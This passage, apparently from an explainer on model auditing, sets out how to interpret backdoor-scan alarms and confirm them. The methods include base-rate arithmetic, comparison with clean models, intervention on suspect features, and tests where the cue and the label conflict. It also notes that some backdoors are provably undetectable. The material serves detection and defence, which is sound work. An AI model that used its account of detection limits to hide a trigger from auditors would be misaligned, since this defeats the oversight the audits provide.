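A scan that raises no alarm also lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor. If the scanner has the original catch rate and flags 1 per cent of clean models, that chance falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800. This applies only to the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can catch. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient inspection.

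### What to check after an alarm

A second check can make a weak alarm much more useful. If it confirms 90 per cent of the 88 true alarms and only 10 per cent of the 99 false ones, about 79 true and 10 false alarms remain, so 89 per cent of the remaining alarms are true. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first.

An auditor should first compare the model with clean models that have the same architecture and task, using the same unit and attribution method for all of them. This comparison doesn't require knowing what the suspicious item means. In the true-or-false experiment, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the signal in one or two neurons with the signal for the opposite verdict, which removed 53 to 57 per cent of the effect on the answer. They found this in all four ordinary models they tested, which came from different developers, so a similar result in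 one model is not enough to justify an alarm.

If the concentration is still unusual, the next step is to judge whether the decisive item is relevant to the task. A radiologist can say whether a bright spot on an X-ray lies on the lung or on a hospital's label. For triggers in image classifiers, Ex-Ray automates part of this judgment by checking whether the trigger uses features that normally distinguish the two classes. Intervention alone can't replace this judgment, because a natural trigger, such as an antler-like pattern, also changes a clean classifier's answer.

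The auditor should then intervene on the item to find out whether it controls the decision. The auditor shouldn't skip this step, because Antoun and colleagues found features that detected the French trigger perfectly but had almost no effect on the answer. Since the model may have backups for the item, the auditor should both remove it and add it to inputs that lack it. If removing it does little, the auditor should remove it again along with its likely backups. As a control, the auditor should run the same tests on randomly chosen items of the same kind, as the earthquake experiment did with a random direction.

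The last check is to test the model on inputs where the cue and the right answer disagree. Ordinary test data can't show whether the model relies on the cue if the two nearly always agree. For the lynx classifier, the auditor needs photographs of lynxes without the watermark and of other animals with it. For a reward model suspected of favouring length, the auditor can compare its scores for short correct answers and long wrong ones. For a suspected backdoor, the auditor can add the recovered trigger to inputs whose right answer differs from the backdoor's output.

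These tests measure the model's behaviour directly, so they don't depend on the choice of unit or index. But editing an input can confuse a model for other reasons, so the auditor should also paste in an unfamiliar logo of the same size as the watermark. Even if 30 photographs of other animals with the watermark produce no "lynx" label, the true error rate on such pictures could be almost 10 per cent, by the same calculation as for the 13 clean models.
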